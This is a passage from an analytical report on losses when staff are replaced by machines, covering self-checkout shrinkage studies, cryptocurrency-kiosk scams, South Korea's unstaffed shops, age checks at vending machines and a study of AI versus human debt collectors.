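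The criminologist Matt Hopkins collected data from 39 retailers for a 2026 study. According to his employer, the University of Leicester, shoppers missed a scan in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, at an average cost of €2.50. They chose the wrong item from the menu in about 0.2% of transactions, at an average cost of €1.50. Walkaways, in which shoppers leave without paying, were much rarer but cost €88 each, about as much as 35 missed scans.

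A shop's records rarely show whether a shopper meant to leave without paying. Taylor (2016), in *Supermarket Self-Checkouts and Retail Theft*, describes a man who left a Waitrose with a trolley of groceries he hadn't paid for. He blamed the new self-scanning system, and he went back and paid when the store contacted him. A thief could have given the same explanation. The retailers in Hopkins's study attributed between 6% and 80% of these losses to theft, a range so wide that it mostly reflects how little they know about the cause.

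Sales patterns occasionally reveal that shoppers are entering the wrong item on purpose. Taylor describes an Australian supermarket chain that had sold more carrots than it had in stock. In one week, over 1,000 self-checkout transactions had included more than three one-kilogram bags of carrots. Honest shoppers who struggle with the menu should sometimes pick an item that costs more than theirs, and they have no reason to keep picking carrots.

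### Assigning a loss to the machines

Shrinkage is the difference, caused by theft, error and waste, between the stock or revenue a retailer should have and what it has. Suppose a shop receives goods with a retail value of €1 million, sells €900,000 worth and counts €90,000 worth on its shelves. The missing €10,000 is 1.1% of sales. Nobody can tell from the count whether a shoplifter, a cashier or a wrong delivery note was responsible, and many shops count only once a year.

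Researchers can estimate how much shrinkage comes from self-checkouts by comparing stores with and without them. This captures every kind of loss but may also pick up other differences between the stores, since larger supermarkets are more likely to have the machines. Video of the scanning area shows missed scans but not items entered as cheaper ones, such as grapes as carrots. Staff can also re-scan a random sample of baskets after checkout, although this works well only if they check every item.

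A store with an AI refund agent would have better records, because each refund is a separate entry with a name, a date and a reason. But the store would still need to inspect a random sample of returned goods to learn how many of the reasons were false.

### Why Adrian Beck's answer changed

In ECR Retail Loss' *The Impact and Control of Losses at the Self Checkout* (2011), the criminologist Adrian Beck concluded from limited evidence that self-checkouts had little or no effect on shrinkage. His best data came from a large British supermarket chain, which compared 66 high-risk stores that had self-checkouts to 38 that didn't. Shrinkage differed by 0.03% of sales, which was not significant. At an American chain, data from cameras linked to the tills suggested that cashiers failed to scan 0.007% of items and customers 0.002%.

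Both results look weaker in hindsight. Only about 5% of the American chain's items went through self-checkouts. If the British chain's share was similarly low, the loss rate Beck published in 2018 would imply about 5 basis points of extra shrinkage, which is close to the 3 that the British chain found and hard to detect in a hundred stores. The American miss rates are also implausibly low. With ten items per basket, customers would have missed a scan in about one transaction in 4,000, whereas the lowest rate in Hopkins's study is one in 100. The early system probably failed to detect most missed scans by both cashiers and customers.

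Beck and Hopkins analysed nearly 12 million shopping trips at four British retailers between 2013 and 2015. They found significantly higher losses with self-checkouts and mobile scanning, according to ASIS International's *Crime of Opportunity*.

Beck's *Self-Checkout in Retail* (ECR Retail Loss, 2018) used data from 13 retailers. Four of them compared stores with and without self-checkout machines, and all four had higher shrinkage in the stores with machines. It was 8% higher at a retailer that didn't sell groceries, had at most four machines per store and watched them closely. At the three grocers it was between 33% and 147% higher. The 147% figure came from only 32 stores, whose machines didn't weigh the shopping. The same grocer's 740 stores with machines that did weigh it lost 52% more than its stores without machines.

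Beck couldn't check whether the groups of stores were otherwise alike. But shrinkage also rose with self-checkout use, and was up to 21 basis points higher in stores where 55–60% of transactions went through the machines than in stores where just over 30% did.

Two retailers also supplied video analysis covering €72 billion of self-checkout sales. The value of unscanned items was equivalent to 0.44% of those sales. Both retailers had switched off their weight checks, so the figure may be too high for other shops. It also understates total loss because it leaves out walkaways and items scanned as cheaper ones. Beck's rule of thumb is that for every 1% of sales that goes through self-checkouts, a shop should expect to lose an extra basis point (0.01%) of its total sales, which equals 1% of its self-checkout sales.

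More than half of this rate is therefore Beck's judgement, although more recent figures partly support it. In a 2025 survey by ECR Retail Loss, the few retailers that measured walkaways typically put them at 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales. Adding the 0.44% for unscanned items gives a total of 0.74% to 1.14%.

*Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (Beck, 2022) surveyed 93 retailers in 25 countries. On average, they estimated that self-checkouts caused 20% of their unexplained losses, or 23% among the third that had researched the question. They thought 43% of the losses at fixed machines were deliberate. These figures are mostly the opinions of loss-prevention staff. Two-thirds of the retailers also believed the problem was getting worse.

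Since 2011, retailers had become better at measuring losses, far more of their sales had moved to self-checkouts, and some had turned off weight checks to reduce the number of alerts. Beck had recommended at most four machines per attendant in 2011, but ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (2022), his survey of over 6,000 staff, found that 38% of the attendants surveyed had seven or more. Shoppers had also had ten years to learn how to fool the machines. Nobody has measured how much each of these changes contributed to the rise in reported losses, so that rise isn't good evidence that shoppers became less honest.

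### How total loss rises with use

Beck's rate makes it possible to estimate what happens as a shop moves sales to machines. If b is shrinkage without machines and s is the share of sales that goes through them, both in per cent, then

total loss = b + 0.01 × s

The table applies this to a shop with €10 million in annual sales. Beck used 0.67% as average grocery shrinkage in 2018 and 1.5% in 2022, so the table shows results for both rates.

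| Share of sales through machines | Extra loss | Total loss if b = 0.67% | Increase | Total loss if b = 1.5% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €67,000 | – | €150,000 | – |
| 25% | €25,000 | €92,000 | 37% | €175,000 | 17% |
| 41% | €41,000 | €108,000 | 61% | €191,000 | 27% |
| 50% | €50,000 | €117,000 | 75% | €200,000 | 33% |

The extra loss in euros is the same in both cases, but the percentage increase is less than half as large when the baseline is higher. A reported "75% rise" is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline. Beck's averages also include shops that already had machines, so neither average is quite the right value for b.

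The formula needs the share of sales that goes through self-checkouts, which can differ from the share of transactions. Neerman (2026) reports in *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage* that self-checkouts handled 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales in Hopkins's study, because people with large shops tend to go to a cashier. Using 54% would overstate the extra loss by about a third.

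Hopkins found that losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after installation. Losses were also 33% higher in stores with machines than in stores without them, according to The Grocer. With 41% of sales going through machines, Beck's rate implies a 27% increase from the higher baseline, which fits these figures reasonably well. But the lower baseline gives the same increase if the rate is only 0.44, as measured from the video. Hopkins's percentages therefore support the view that the machines increase losses, but they don't show whether Beck's rate is right.

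The Grocer also reports that self-checkout losses have grown since 2018 as a share of store sales, while Convenience Store reports that total losses are no higher. Both can be true if shops have cut their other losses, or if some thieves who used to hide goods in their coats now take them through the self-checkout. But such displacement alone wouldn't explain the 22% rise in total losses after installation.

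### Do the machines turn honest shoppers into thieves?

Emmeline Taylor thinks self-checkouts probably lead some customers to start stealing. She calls these customers SWIPERS, short for "seemingly well-intentioned patrons engaging in routine shoplifting", and argues that most of them wouldn't steal in any other way. Professional thieves use self-checkouts too, but they would find another method if the machines were removed.

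Taylor sorts SWIPERS by what they tell themselves. Some take things by accident, and may never find out. Those who pass off grapes as carrots regard it as cheating rather than stealing, since they do pay something. Others feel the shop owes them compensation because they scan their own shopping, or because it has put cashiers out of work. Frustrated shoppers mean to pay, but when an item won't scan they give up and take it anyway. She adds that some people simply enjoy getting away with it.

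Such excuses lower F, the penalty in the decision rule, as well as m, the moral and social burden. Shops are reluctant to accuse paying customers, and one person Beck interviewed in 2018 described training attendants to act as though the shopper had used the machine wrongly. If a shopper has scanned three of ten yoghurts, the attendant offers to help with the rest. This protects honest customers from false accusations, but it also means that a thief who gets caught usually only has to pay for the unscanned items.

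An AI refund agent would leave less room for this excuse. A shopper can steal at a self-checkout by failing to scan an item, but the man with the coat has to say that he never wore it. He might still blame the agent if it misunderstood him or offered no option that fitted his case. Resentment about lost jobs and poor service could carry over largely unchanged.

Taylor's evidence that self-checkouts create new thieves is thin, as she partly acknowledges. A Home Office survey found that 86% of supermarkets with self-checkouts had suffered shoplifting, compared with 52% of those without. But this counts every store that had any shoplifting, and a big supermarket is more likely both to have self-checkouts and to have at least one thief. She also cites a survey by VoucherCodesPro, a discount website, in which 19% of 2,634 adults admitted stealing at self-checkouts. According to Taylor, 57% of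 those who admitted it had begun by accident or with an item that wouldn't scan, and had carried on once they saw how easy it was. But her table shows only that 57% gave up on an item that wouldn't scan, and that 6% hadn't realised at the time. Neither answer shows that anyone began by accident and then kept stealing.

A better test would compare the same people's theft in shops with and without machines, but neither of the surveys Taylor uses appears to have made this comparison. The Zurich coin-toss experiment does show that people randomly assigned to a machine lie more than those assigned to a person. This makes it plausible that some shoppers steal only at self-checkouts, but it doesn't show that they account for most of the loss.

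### The case for honest error

Much of the loss may come from error rather than theft. In Beck's 2011 survey of 955 attendants, 46% said customers had trouble scanning barcodes at least once an hour. In *Self-Checkout* (2020), Gamman, Ekblom and Doruff found that shops had "plonked" machines wherever they would fit and that shoppers weren't always sure what to do. Beck also describes an alcoholic drink that carried both a shipping barcode and a retail one. A customer who scanned the shipping barcode could easily think he had bought the drink.

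The goods that shoppers fail to scan are also fairly ordinary. In a year of checks on customers who used handheld scanners, one British grocer recorded 486,000 unscanned items, worth about €2.50 each on average. Reusable carrier bags were the most common, followed by loose bananas and milk, and the top twenty products made up only 6% of the total. Packs of beer ranked first by value, but the grocer suspected that their multiple barcodes confused shoppers. Thieves who chose their targets carefully would probably take a narrower range of more expensive products.

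Small error rates also add up over many items. If a shopper has a 1.8% chance of making a mistake with each item, they will make at least one mistake in about 30% of 20-item baskets and 60% of 50-item baskets. Beck calculated similar chances from checks of real baskets. A shop could therefore find errors in most large baskets even if every customer were honest and fairly careful.

Honest mistakes should sometimes cost the customer money. Of every 100 scanning errors at three retailers, 77 were missed items and 23 were items scanned twice. Customers gain nothing by scanning an item twice, so the double scans give a rough measure of carelessness. If honest shoppers miss items at least as often as they scan them twice, then at least 23 of the 77 missed items were accidents, and at most 70% were deliberate. The true share is probably well below that, because people notice an extra charge more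 readily than a missing one. This estimate again comes from handheld scanners, but it casts doubt on the retailers' highest guess, 80%.

Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer that most self-checkout loss comes from "ordinary people making everyday mistakes". The study's strongest evidence for this is that customers corrected themselves more than 80% of the time when an on-screen message asked them to check or re-scan an item. However, a thief who sees that message also has good reason to scan the item, so the result doesn't show that the losses were accidental, though it does show that shops can prevent many of them.

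### What shoppers admit and what audits find

Besides the VoucherCodesPro survey, Taylor cites one by Watchmywallet, a money-saving website, in which almost a third of 4,952 people admitted stealing. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's website, mentions a survey by the loan marketplace LendingTree in which 15% admitted it. The Grocer asked British shoppers about failing to scan items rather than about theft, and almost 40% said they had done so at least once. The audits in the table come from Beck's 2018 study and cover only handheld scanners.

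| Evidence | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of self-reported theft | 15–30% of people admit it | People who won't admit it, and usually how often others do it |
| The Grocer's survey | Almost 40% have failed to scan an item | Whether they meant to, and errors they never noticed |
| 17 million partial audits | 2.88% of baskets contain an error | Most errors, since staff check only a few items |
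| Nearly 20,000 full audits | 43.4% of baskets contain an error | Intent, and goods scanned as something cheaper |

The surveys count people and the audits count baskets, so the percentages aren't comparable. Suppose 19% of shoppers steal, but only on one trip in twenty (an invented figure). Fewer than 1% of baskets would then contain a theft, and an auditor could hardly notice those among the 43% that contain some error. Taylor also warns that the survey companies wanted publicity and didn't publish their sampling methods.

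Partial audits find much less loss than full ones because an attendant who checks five items in a basket of fifty has only a one-in-ten chance of finding a single unscanned item. The full audits imply a net loss of 4.68% of handheld sales, compared with 0.31% from the partial ones. All the full audits came from a single retailer, but it chose customers at random, so its figure is probably nearer the truth. A store that spot-checks its AI agent's refunds could underestimate false claims in the same way if it checks only one detail of each claim.

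### Cashiers who undercharge their friends

A cashier can pass a friend's shopping over the counter without scanning all of it, which the trade calls sweethearting. Prediction 5 was that staff theft and collusion fall when staff leave, and a self-checkout removes this opportunity. In a survey of 800 customers and employees that Taylor cites, 67% admitted taking part in sweethearting within the previous two months. She also cites an estimate that sweethearting costs the industry nearly $80 billion a year. That would be two-thirds of the $119 billion she gives for all shrinkage, so the estimate is either too high or covers more than shops.

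At the American chain in Beck's 2011 study, cashiers were about three times as likely as customers to miss any given item. The chain attributed most of the misses to faulty barcodes and lazy staff rather than to favours for friends, so the difference is weaker evidence of such favours than it first seems.

Nobody appears to have measured how much sweethearting falls when shops install self-checkouts. However, the comparisons of total shrinkage already include any such fall, and the total still rises by 22% on average. In an ordinary supermarket, any reduction in staff theft therefore seems to be smaller than the increase in customer theft and error. The opposite could be true in a shop whose cashiers steal a great deal.

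### Abuse of attendants

In Beck's 2022 survey, 32% of attendants said violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly in their area. Most (59%) usually worked alone. Nearly two-thirds couldn't cope with their machines, or could cope only when the shop was quiet. Attendants with more machines reported abuse more often, and attendants blamed the abuse partly on low staffing and unreliable equipment.

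Self-checkouts annoy many people. In a survey of 1,017 British adults cited by Taylor, 83% disliked the "unexpected item in bagging area" message and 73% complained that staff were slow to respond. In both cases, the attendant then has to deal with the customer. But shops with more machines per attendant may also be busier or in rougher areas, so the survey doesn't prove that having more machines per attendant causes abuse.

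Prediction 2 was that attacks on staff fall when the staff leave, though customers may direct their anger at whoever remains. The survey is consistent with customers directing their anger at the remaining staff, but it can't show whether attacks fall, because it has no data from cashiers on abuse at staffed tills. If one attendant replaces six cashiers, she could suffer three times as much abuse as each of them did, even if the shop's total halved. A company that replaces a call centre with an AI agent should expect the same problem among the few employees who take over failed calls, and it should measure abuse per worker as well as in total.

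### Item limits, staffed lanes and gates

Retailers were having doubts about self-checkouts by December 2023, when Fortune (2023) described shops struggling with theft and workers having to monitor both customers and machines. An undated newsletter by Dremin reports that the British grocer Booths removed the machines from 26 of its 28 stores, and that Morrisons removed some from about 20. It also reports that in the United States, Dollar General removed them from 300 high-loss stores and set a five-item limit at its remaining self-service lanes, while Target set a limit of ten. Several of these decisions date from before 2025, and the newsletter gives no figures for their effect on theft. Hopkins found that 54% of transactions go through self-checkouts where shops offer them, which suggests that retailers are adjusting how they use the machines rather than generally abandoning them.

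An item limit keeps out large baskets, which are more likely to contain errors. In the full audits, 25.6% of baskets with fewer than 15 items had at least one error, compared with 67.7% of those with 57 or more. But these figures imply that the error rate per item was no higher in the large baskets, at most 2% compared with at least 2.1% in the small ones. If fixed machines are similar, a limit reduces losses mainly by sending sales back to cashiers, and the customers who stay at the machines won't scan any more accurately.

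It is a close call whether moving sales back to cashiers would prevent enough loss to cover the added wages. Taylor cites a 2008 estimate by IBM, which sold self-checkouts, that a cashier costs $1 for every $100 of shopping and that using one attendant for four machines saves 75 cents of that dollar. Moving $100 of sales back to a cashier would then cost 75 cents. It would prevent $1 of loss at Beck's rate, but only 44 cents at the rate measured from the video.

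Staffing rules address the attendant's workload more directly. In Beck's survey, 84% of attendants thought one person should look after no more than six machines, and 96% thought extra staff would be effective, although attendants would themselves benefit from more colleagues. Long Beach, California, passed an ordinance in 2025 that requires one employee for every three self-checkouts and limits customers to 15 items. No comparison of losses before and after the ordinance appears to be available.

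One of the few measured results comes from exit gates, which open when the customer scans a receipt. One retailer in Hopkins's study reported that walkaways fell by 28% and that store losses fell by 30 to 40 basis points over 12 months. The reduction in walkaways can't account for a fall in losses that large. If walkaways cost 0.3–0.7% of self-checkout sales and 41% of sales go through the machines, preventing 28% of them saves only about 3 to 8 basis points. The gates may also have stopped theft by people who never went near a checkout, or the retailer may have made other changes during the year.

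In a National Retail Federation survey described in SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study*, American retailers reported less shoplifting in 2025 but more fraud. Tighter controls at self-checkouts might have contributed to both changes by pushing some thieves towards other methods, such as false refunds. The survey can't show this. Police figures are unlikely to show it either, because 63% of the retailers said they report fewer than half of their thefts to the police.

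## Kiosks and premises with no staff

A self-checkout usually has an attendant nearby, but cryptocurrency kiosks, many small shops in South Korea and some Nordic libraries in the evening have no staff present. The owner can lose stock and fittings. Customers also have no staff to protect them, and at the kiosks they lose far more money than the owner does.

### Cryptocurrency kiosks and the bank teller

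A cryptocurrency kiosk looks like a cash machine. The customer feeds in banknotes and scans a code, and the machine sends bitcoin or another digital currency to the account the code identifies. In a typical scam, a caller posing as an official frightens someone into withdrawing their savings, directs them to a kiosk and supplies the code for the caller's account. Kiosk Marketplace's *Crypto kiosk fraud topped $389M in 2025* (2026) notes that such payments are fast and hard to trace.

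The FBI received 13,460 complaints in 2025 about scams involving these kiosks, with losses of $389 million. In 2024 there were 10,593 complaints and losses of $246 million (CU Times, *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*, 2026), so the average loss rose from about $23,000 to $29,000. People over 50 lost $302 million, more than three-quarters of the 2025 total. The FBI counts the whole loss from any scam that involved a kiosk, so some of the money didn't go through one. But AARP, an American organisation for older people, points out that many victims never report their losses.

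In these scams the customer is the target, and the offender may be in another country. A guardian on the spot can't confront the offender, only try to persuade the customer to stop. The warning signs the FBI lists are the kind of thing a good teller would notice: a first large withdrawal, a request for big notes, a phone call still in progress, and nervousness when someone asks what the cash is for.

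Most victims of kiosk scams have already had a chance to speak to a bank teller. The Record reports that criminals usually begin by telling victims how to get the money out of the bank. But the teller sees only a withdrawal, and a coached customer can give an innocent reason for it. The customer doesn't bring out the stranger's code until they reach the kiosk, where there is nobody to ask whose it is. If the customer had asked the bank to transfer the money instead, the teller would also have seen where it was going.

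Training seems to make tellers better at this. When researchers at Virginia Tech evaluated AARP's BankSafe course, trained staff saved customers about sixteen times as much money as untrained staff. The exact multiple is uncertain because one or two large rescues can dominate such a total, but it is believable that training helps. The evaluation doesn't show how much money a teller standing beside a kiosk would save. The FBI's figures don't allow a fair comparison between kiosks and bank counters either, because they leave out the people whom tellers turned back and the legitimate money that went through the kiosks.

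Some American states have limited how much a customer can pay in. California set a limit of $1,000 a day from 2024. The state has nearly 12% of the US population but accounted for 7% of the 2025 complaints and 6% of the losses. The limit may have helped, but the lower shares could also mean that California had fewer kiosks per person. The average loss there was still about $24,600, or 25 days of payments at the limit, so victims must have paid over several weeks, used more than one operator or also sent money by other routes. A limit mainly gives a relative or a bank more time to notice the fraud.

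On-screen warnings cost less but are probably less effective, because the scammer may be on the phone telling the victim why to ignore them. The FBI tells customers to stop if the kiosk's operator calls to warn that a payment looks like fraud, so at least some operators have people checking payments.

An AI agent built into the kiosk could ask the teller's question before accepting any cash. In the Zurich coin-toss experiment, people lied more readily to a recorded voice than to a person, and a coached victim might also lie more readily to the agent. The agent would therefore need to be able to delay a suspicious payment whatever the customer answered.

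### Theft from South Korea's unstaffed shops

South Korea had about 12,000 unstaffed shops in June 2026, according to card-payment data reported in *편하게 돈번다고? 더 힘들다"…속타는 무인점포* (강, 2026). Laundries were the most common, followed by karaoke rooms and ice-cream shops. In a typical snack shop, customers scan their own goods and pay at a machine while cameras record them.

The police figures in the table come from Asia Business Daily's *Are Police Becoming Private Security Firms?*

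| Year | Reported thefts | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (March–December) | 3,514 | 351 |
| 2022 | 6,018 | 502 |
| 2023 | 10,847 | 904 |
| 2024 | 10,769 | 897 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 11,015 | 918 |

*韩国低龄未成年人盗窃数量激增* (荆, 2026) reports that thefts more than tripled between 2021 and 2025. But the 2021 figure covers only ten months, and the monthly average rose by a factor of about 2.6. Most of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. Police began to count unstaffed shops as a separate category in 2023, according to Financial News' *‘Stealing Lightly’ on the Rise as Unmanned Stores Proliferate* (2026), so some of that increase may be due to the change in record-keeping.

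The number of shops also increased fourfold between 2020 and early 2025, according to Samsung Card's data, and this growth is more than enough to account for the rise in thefts. Reported thefts have hardly changed since 2023, while the number of active shops rose 19% in the three years to June 2026. So reported thefts per shop have probably fallen slightly, to about one a year. This figure is rough because the card data miss purchases through some payment platforms, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Service without a smile*, and the police may define an unstaffed shop differently.

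Actual theft is certainly higher than reported. A café owner told 강 that people walk off with bundles of straws and tissues, and that he often ignores it because going through a day's video is more trouble than the loss. If owners are reporting a smaller share of thefts than they used to, the apparent fall in thefts per shop may not be real.

It is also unclear how much worse theft is at unstaffed shops than at staffed ones. In 2023 police recorded 10,847 thefts at unstaffed shops, 8,861 at large discount stores and 8,585 at supermarkets and other retail shops. These counts are not adjusted for the number of shops, customers or sales, though Financial News treats them as a sign of how vulnerable unstaffed shops are. Staff and cameras may also detect different thefts.

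### Children, ice cream and cash boxes

Most of the thefts are small. In *Human-free retail is not risk-free*, Yoon (2023) reports that the Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice found the owner lost less than 10,000 won (about $8) in 38% of cases, and at least a million won in fewer than 1%. Teenagers were responsible for 57% of the cases. In the institute's Seoul data for 2020 to 2022, minors who stole from these shops averaged 12 offences each, nearly twice as many as adults, and about 92% of such cases involved two or more people.

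Other figures on age don't agree. The security company S-1 found that teenagers made up 52% of offenders at its clients' shops, according to Asia Business Daily's *Teenagers Rob Unmanned Stores During Holidays... Targeting 'Cash'*. But in Asia Business Daily's *In Unmanned Store, Repeatedly 'Sneaking' Ice Cream*, only 104 of 489 suspects (21%) in late 2022 were minors. That article's theft totals are less than a quarter of the national ones, so it probably covers only part of the country. Counting people instead of cases could also explain some of the gap. If minors commit 57% of the thefts and each commits twice as many as an adult, they make up only about 40% of the thieves.

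Customers at unstaffed shops are young too, with 78% in their forties or younger, compared with 54% at shops in general. Many of the unstaffed shops sell ice cream and snacks near schools. A high share of teenage customers would partly explain the high share of teenage thieves.

Thefts of all kinds by 10- to 14-year-olds rose 76% between 2021 and 2025, and 荆 reports that police and experts connect this with the spread of unstaffed shops. The study *형사미성년자 가담 절도범죄의 양상 및 시사점 연구* gives some support. In the 103 court judgments it examined on thefts involving children under 14, unstaffed shops were the most common target. Adult accomplices often used the child as a shield. However, children under 14 can't stand trial in South Korea, so these cases reached court because of an older accomplice, and the sample excludes children who stole alone.

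The penalty F in the decision rule is small for a young child, whom the authorities usually just return to parental supervision. Detectability isn't high either. Police fail to identify about three in ten suspects in the thefts that owners report, according to Asia Business Daily's *Unmanned Store Theft Surges 71%*. If owners reported only one theft in ten (an invented figure), a thief would have a 7% chance of being identified. Police in Seoul arrested a man in his sixties accused of stealing from one shop 70 times. The shop stayed open, but by August 2026 police had still not begun a formal investigation, because the owner was abroad and they couldn't confirm the loss or whether he wanted to press charges.

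Thieves who come for cash do more damage. *도박 빚 갚으려고"⋯무인점포 7곳 털고 오토바이 도주한 10대* (김, 2026) describes a 16-year-old suspected of breaking open payment machines at seven shops. He allegedly took about 870,000 won, and the repairs cost about 3.8 million won. The café owner who ignores stolen straws has switched to card-only machines and keeps little stock on display. These changes work even when nobody is watching because they leave little to steal.

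### Who pays for the guarding

Police officers complain that owners of unstaffed shops expect them to supervise the premises. Daum's *Police vexed by petty complaints from unmanned store owners* describes an officer who had to clear schoolchildren out of an ice-cream shop and an owner who asked for a patrol every two hours. Investigating a theft of a few thousand won can require a warrant for bank records and a search of footage from nearby street cameras.

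Lee Yoon-ho, an emeritus professor of police studies, argues that owners should pay for security, as banks do, because they get the profit. Lee Yung-hyeock, another professor, accepts that police can't solve everything but says they still have to protect people's property. Owners could add that police also investigate shoplifting from staffed shops without charging them.

The critics are right that the owners shift some of their costs, but putting a cashier back in every shop would be very expensive. At the 2023 minimum wage of 9,620 won an hour, one cashier around the clock costs about 84 million won a year. Across 12,000 shops that comes to roughly a trillion won, or about 92 million won ($72,000) for each reported theft. Cashiers would also prevent unreported thefts and other trouble, and many shops don't need one all night. Even so, the police probably spend far less than that on a petty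 theft.

A check at the door would cost much less than a cashier. Daum reports that owners refused to install one when police asked, because they expected to lose customers. Owners deserve more criticism for this refusal than for not employing a cashier, because they keep the extra sales from an open door while the public pays for part of the extra theft.

In July 2026 a member of the National Assembly proposed making cameras compulsory in unstaffed shops. The bill followed a dispute over owners who allegedly profit from settlements with people they catch, according to 서울신문's *무인점포 ‘범죄 예방 장치’ 의무화…선 넘은 ‘합의금 장사’ 논란 끝낸다* (2026). Many shops already have plenty of cameras, but Kyungdae Kwak, a professor of police administration, told Asia Business Daily that many people steal in front of them because they doubt anyone will catch them. He recommends card readers that identify who is in the shop.

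The lack of staff also harms some customers. Owners often pin up pictures of alleged thieves, and one in Gwangju published the personal details of three schoolchildren after failing to agree on compensation with their parents. A clerk can ask a child at the door whether he forgot to pay, but an owner who sees an apparent theft on video the next day cannot, and is more likely to make a false accusation.

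In shops with no staff, nobody deals with drunk customers who fight or fall asleep until someone calls the police, and nobody is there to notice that food has gone off. Bizhankook's *From mold to fruit flies* found that none of the several unstaffed food shops its reporters visited met the official hygiene guidelines. The reporters didn't inspect staffed shops for comparison, so their visits can't show that the lack of staff was to blame. Bizhankook also found that a Seoul district office had no procedure for telling the fire service when a new unstaffed shop opened.

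### Locked doors and library cards

Some Korean chains now have shops that are staffed by day and unstaffed at night, when customers must swipe a bank card or scan a code to unlock the door. The convenience chain Emart24 has 1,756 of these hybrid shops. The manager of a Paris Baguette bakery in Seoul said there had been no incidents since her branch changed to this system, but she was speaking to the company's own magazine about one recently converted shop. A chain could get much better evidence by adding locks at some of its unstaffed shops, chosen at random, and comparing their night-time losses with those at the rest.

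Public libraries in Denmark have used a similar arrangement since the 2000s. Librarians work there for part of the day, and at other times registered users open the door with a card and a PIN. Libraries in Sweden and Britain have adopted versions of it, and some British councils don't admit unaccompanied children during unstaffed hours. In *Staffless libraries* (2012), the Danish library researcher Carl Gustav Johannsen reported few serious problems with theft or vandalism. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same libraries with and without staff. Councils may have kept librarians wherever they expected trouble, and, as at railway stations, incidents can go unreported when there are fewer staff.

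Theft is likely to be less common in a library with no staff present than in an ice-cream shop with none. A borrower can already take books home for free, so stealing one only lets him keep it. The door system has his name, and he probably wants to keep using the library. Staff return in the morning and may know him, so they can act as handlers, who influence his behaviour, as well as guardians, who protect the books. One disadvantage is that the locked door also keeps out honest people who have no card.

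Other visitors may deter misconduct, depending on who they are. A reader at the next table is a stranger who might object if someone tore out a page. In the Korean shops, underage thieves mostly arrive with friends, who can't be expected to stop them if they are stealing too. The man who stole 70 times only had to wait until the shop was empty.

Korean shops with open doors mostly sell cheap goods because this limits the loss from each theft, but it doesn't reduce the number of thefts. An owner who makes 200 won on an ice cream has to sell three or four more to cover the cost of each one stolen.

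An AI refund agent that requires customers to log in resembles the locked shop, because every claim is tied to a name and a customer with a long history has an account worth keeping. But identification works only when the user is the dishonest party. If a scam victim uses a kiosk that checks identity, the kiosk records the victim's name and the scammer stays anonymous.

### Age checks at machines

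A 15-year-old who buys cigarettes from a machine pays the full price and won't complain, so the offence doesn't show up in stock counts or police figures. To measure it, researchers have to send in young test buyers and count how many succeed.

*Locking devices on cigarette vending machines* (Forster, Hourigan and Kelder, 1992) reports on St Paul, Minnesota, where the city had ordered businesses to fit locks that kept a machine shut until an employee released it. Under-age buyers' success rate fell by more than half within three months, but had risen part of the way back after a year. Some businesses never fitted the lock, and the lock doesn't stop under-age buyers if an employee releases it without looking up.

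*Shop Floor Compliance with Age Restrictions for Tobacco Sales* (van Hoof, Gosselt and de Jong, 2010) reports a Dutch experiment that compared ordinary tobacco shops with shops where a remote worker had to inspect the buyer and the identity document by camera before the sale could go through. The remote workers refused 15-year-old test buyers far more often than the shop staff did. Both groups were human, so the result doesn't show how well a machine would judge age. But the remote workers had no queue to serve and no other task. In Felson's terms, they had assigned responsibility for the check, while for a busy cashier it was one duty among many.

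The remote system also blocked every sale until somebody approved it, whereas a cashier who forgets to check sells the cigarettes. Software can block sales by default just as easily. It is harder to stop a 15-year-old from using his older brother's card, because a machine that checks only the card will accept it.

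## Misconduct towards AI systems already in service

The best field evidence on how people behave when an AI takes over a worker's job comes from debt collection. A debt collector, like a refund clerk, has to get people to act honestly when it costs them money. The lender's accounts show exactly who paid, though some borrowers pay late because they have no money, not because they are dishonest. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 22 million overdue debts from 2021 and 2022 at a Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers.

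Debt collection also isolates part of the decision rule. The lender knows at once that a payment is late, so detectability is the same whether a person or an AI calls, as are the late fees and the damage to the borrower's credit record. Any difference in repayment should therefore come from m, the moral and social cost, or from how hard and how well the caller presses for the money.

### Two comparisons at one lender

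The lender's callers start phoning borrowers on the second day after a missed payment. Its AI sorted each of the borrower's answers into one of seven categories and replied from a script, in a voice that was easy to recognise as synthetic. It usually asked the borrower to pay within two hours.

The first comparison, a regression discontinuity design, uses a cut-off in the size of the debt. Debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal left went to the AI and almost always stayed with it, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day at the latest. Someone who owes 299 yuan is probably much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden jump in repayment at 300 yuan should be due to the caller. Choi and colleagues checked five other characteristics of the loans and borrowers and found no jump at the cut-off in any of them.

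The second comparison is a randomised trial. Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of the larger debts whose borrowers were late for the second time. Humans called half of these borrowers from the start. The AI called the other half for four days, and humans took over on day 6.

The table shows how much less the lender had collected per 1,000 yuan overdue where it used AI. Payments count for slightly less the later they arrive.

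| Days overdue | Small debts, AI throughout | Larger debts, AI for four days and then humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 yuan | 90 yuan |
| 5 | – | 120 yuan |
| 10 | – | 20 yuan |
| 30 | 90 yuan | 8 yuan |
| 360 | About 50 yuan | 7 yuan |

The early figures for small debts are hard to interpret because the AI also made some of the first calls to borrowers just above the 300-yuan cut-off. Choi and colleagues give the AI's share of those debts as about 80% in one passage and 20% in another. The comparison is clearer from day 6, when humans handled every debt just above the cut-off.

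In the trial, human callers had collected about 500 yuan of every 1,000 by day 5, and the AI about 380. Humans then took over the AI's calls and cut the gap to about 20 yuan by day 10. After a year, the group first called by the AI had still repaid 7 yuan less. That is only about 1% of what the other group repaid, but it is odd that four days of AI calls still made a difference after almost a year of human ones.

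The effect also extended to later payments. Among borrowers who had dealt only with humans, 60% missed their next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those the AI had called first, and the gap was still 1.3 points at the twelfth payment.

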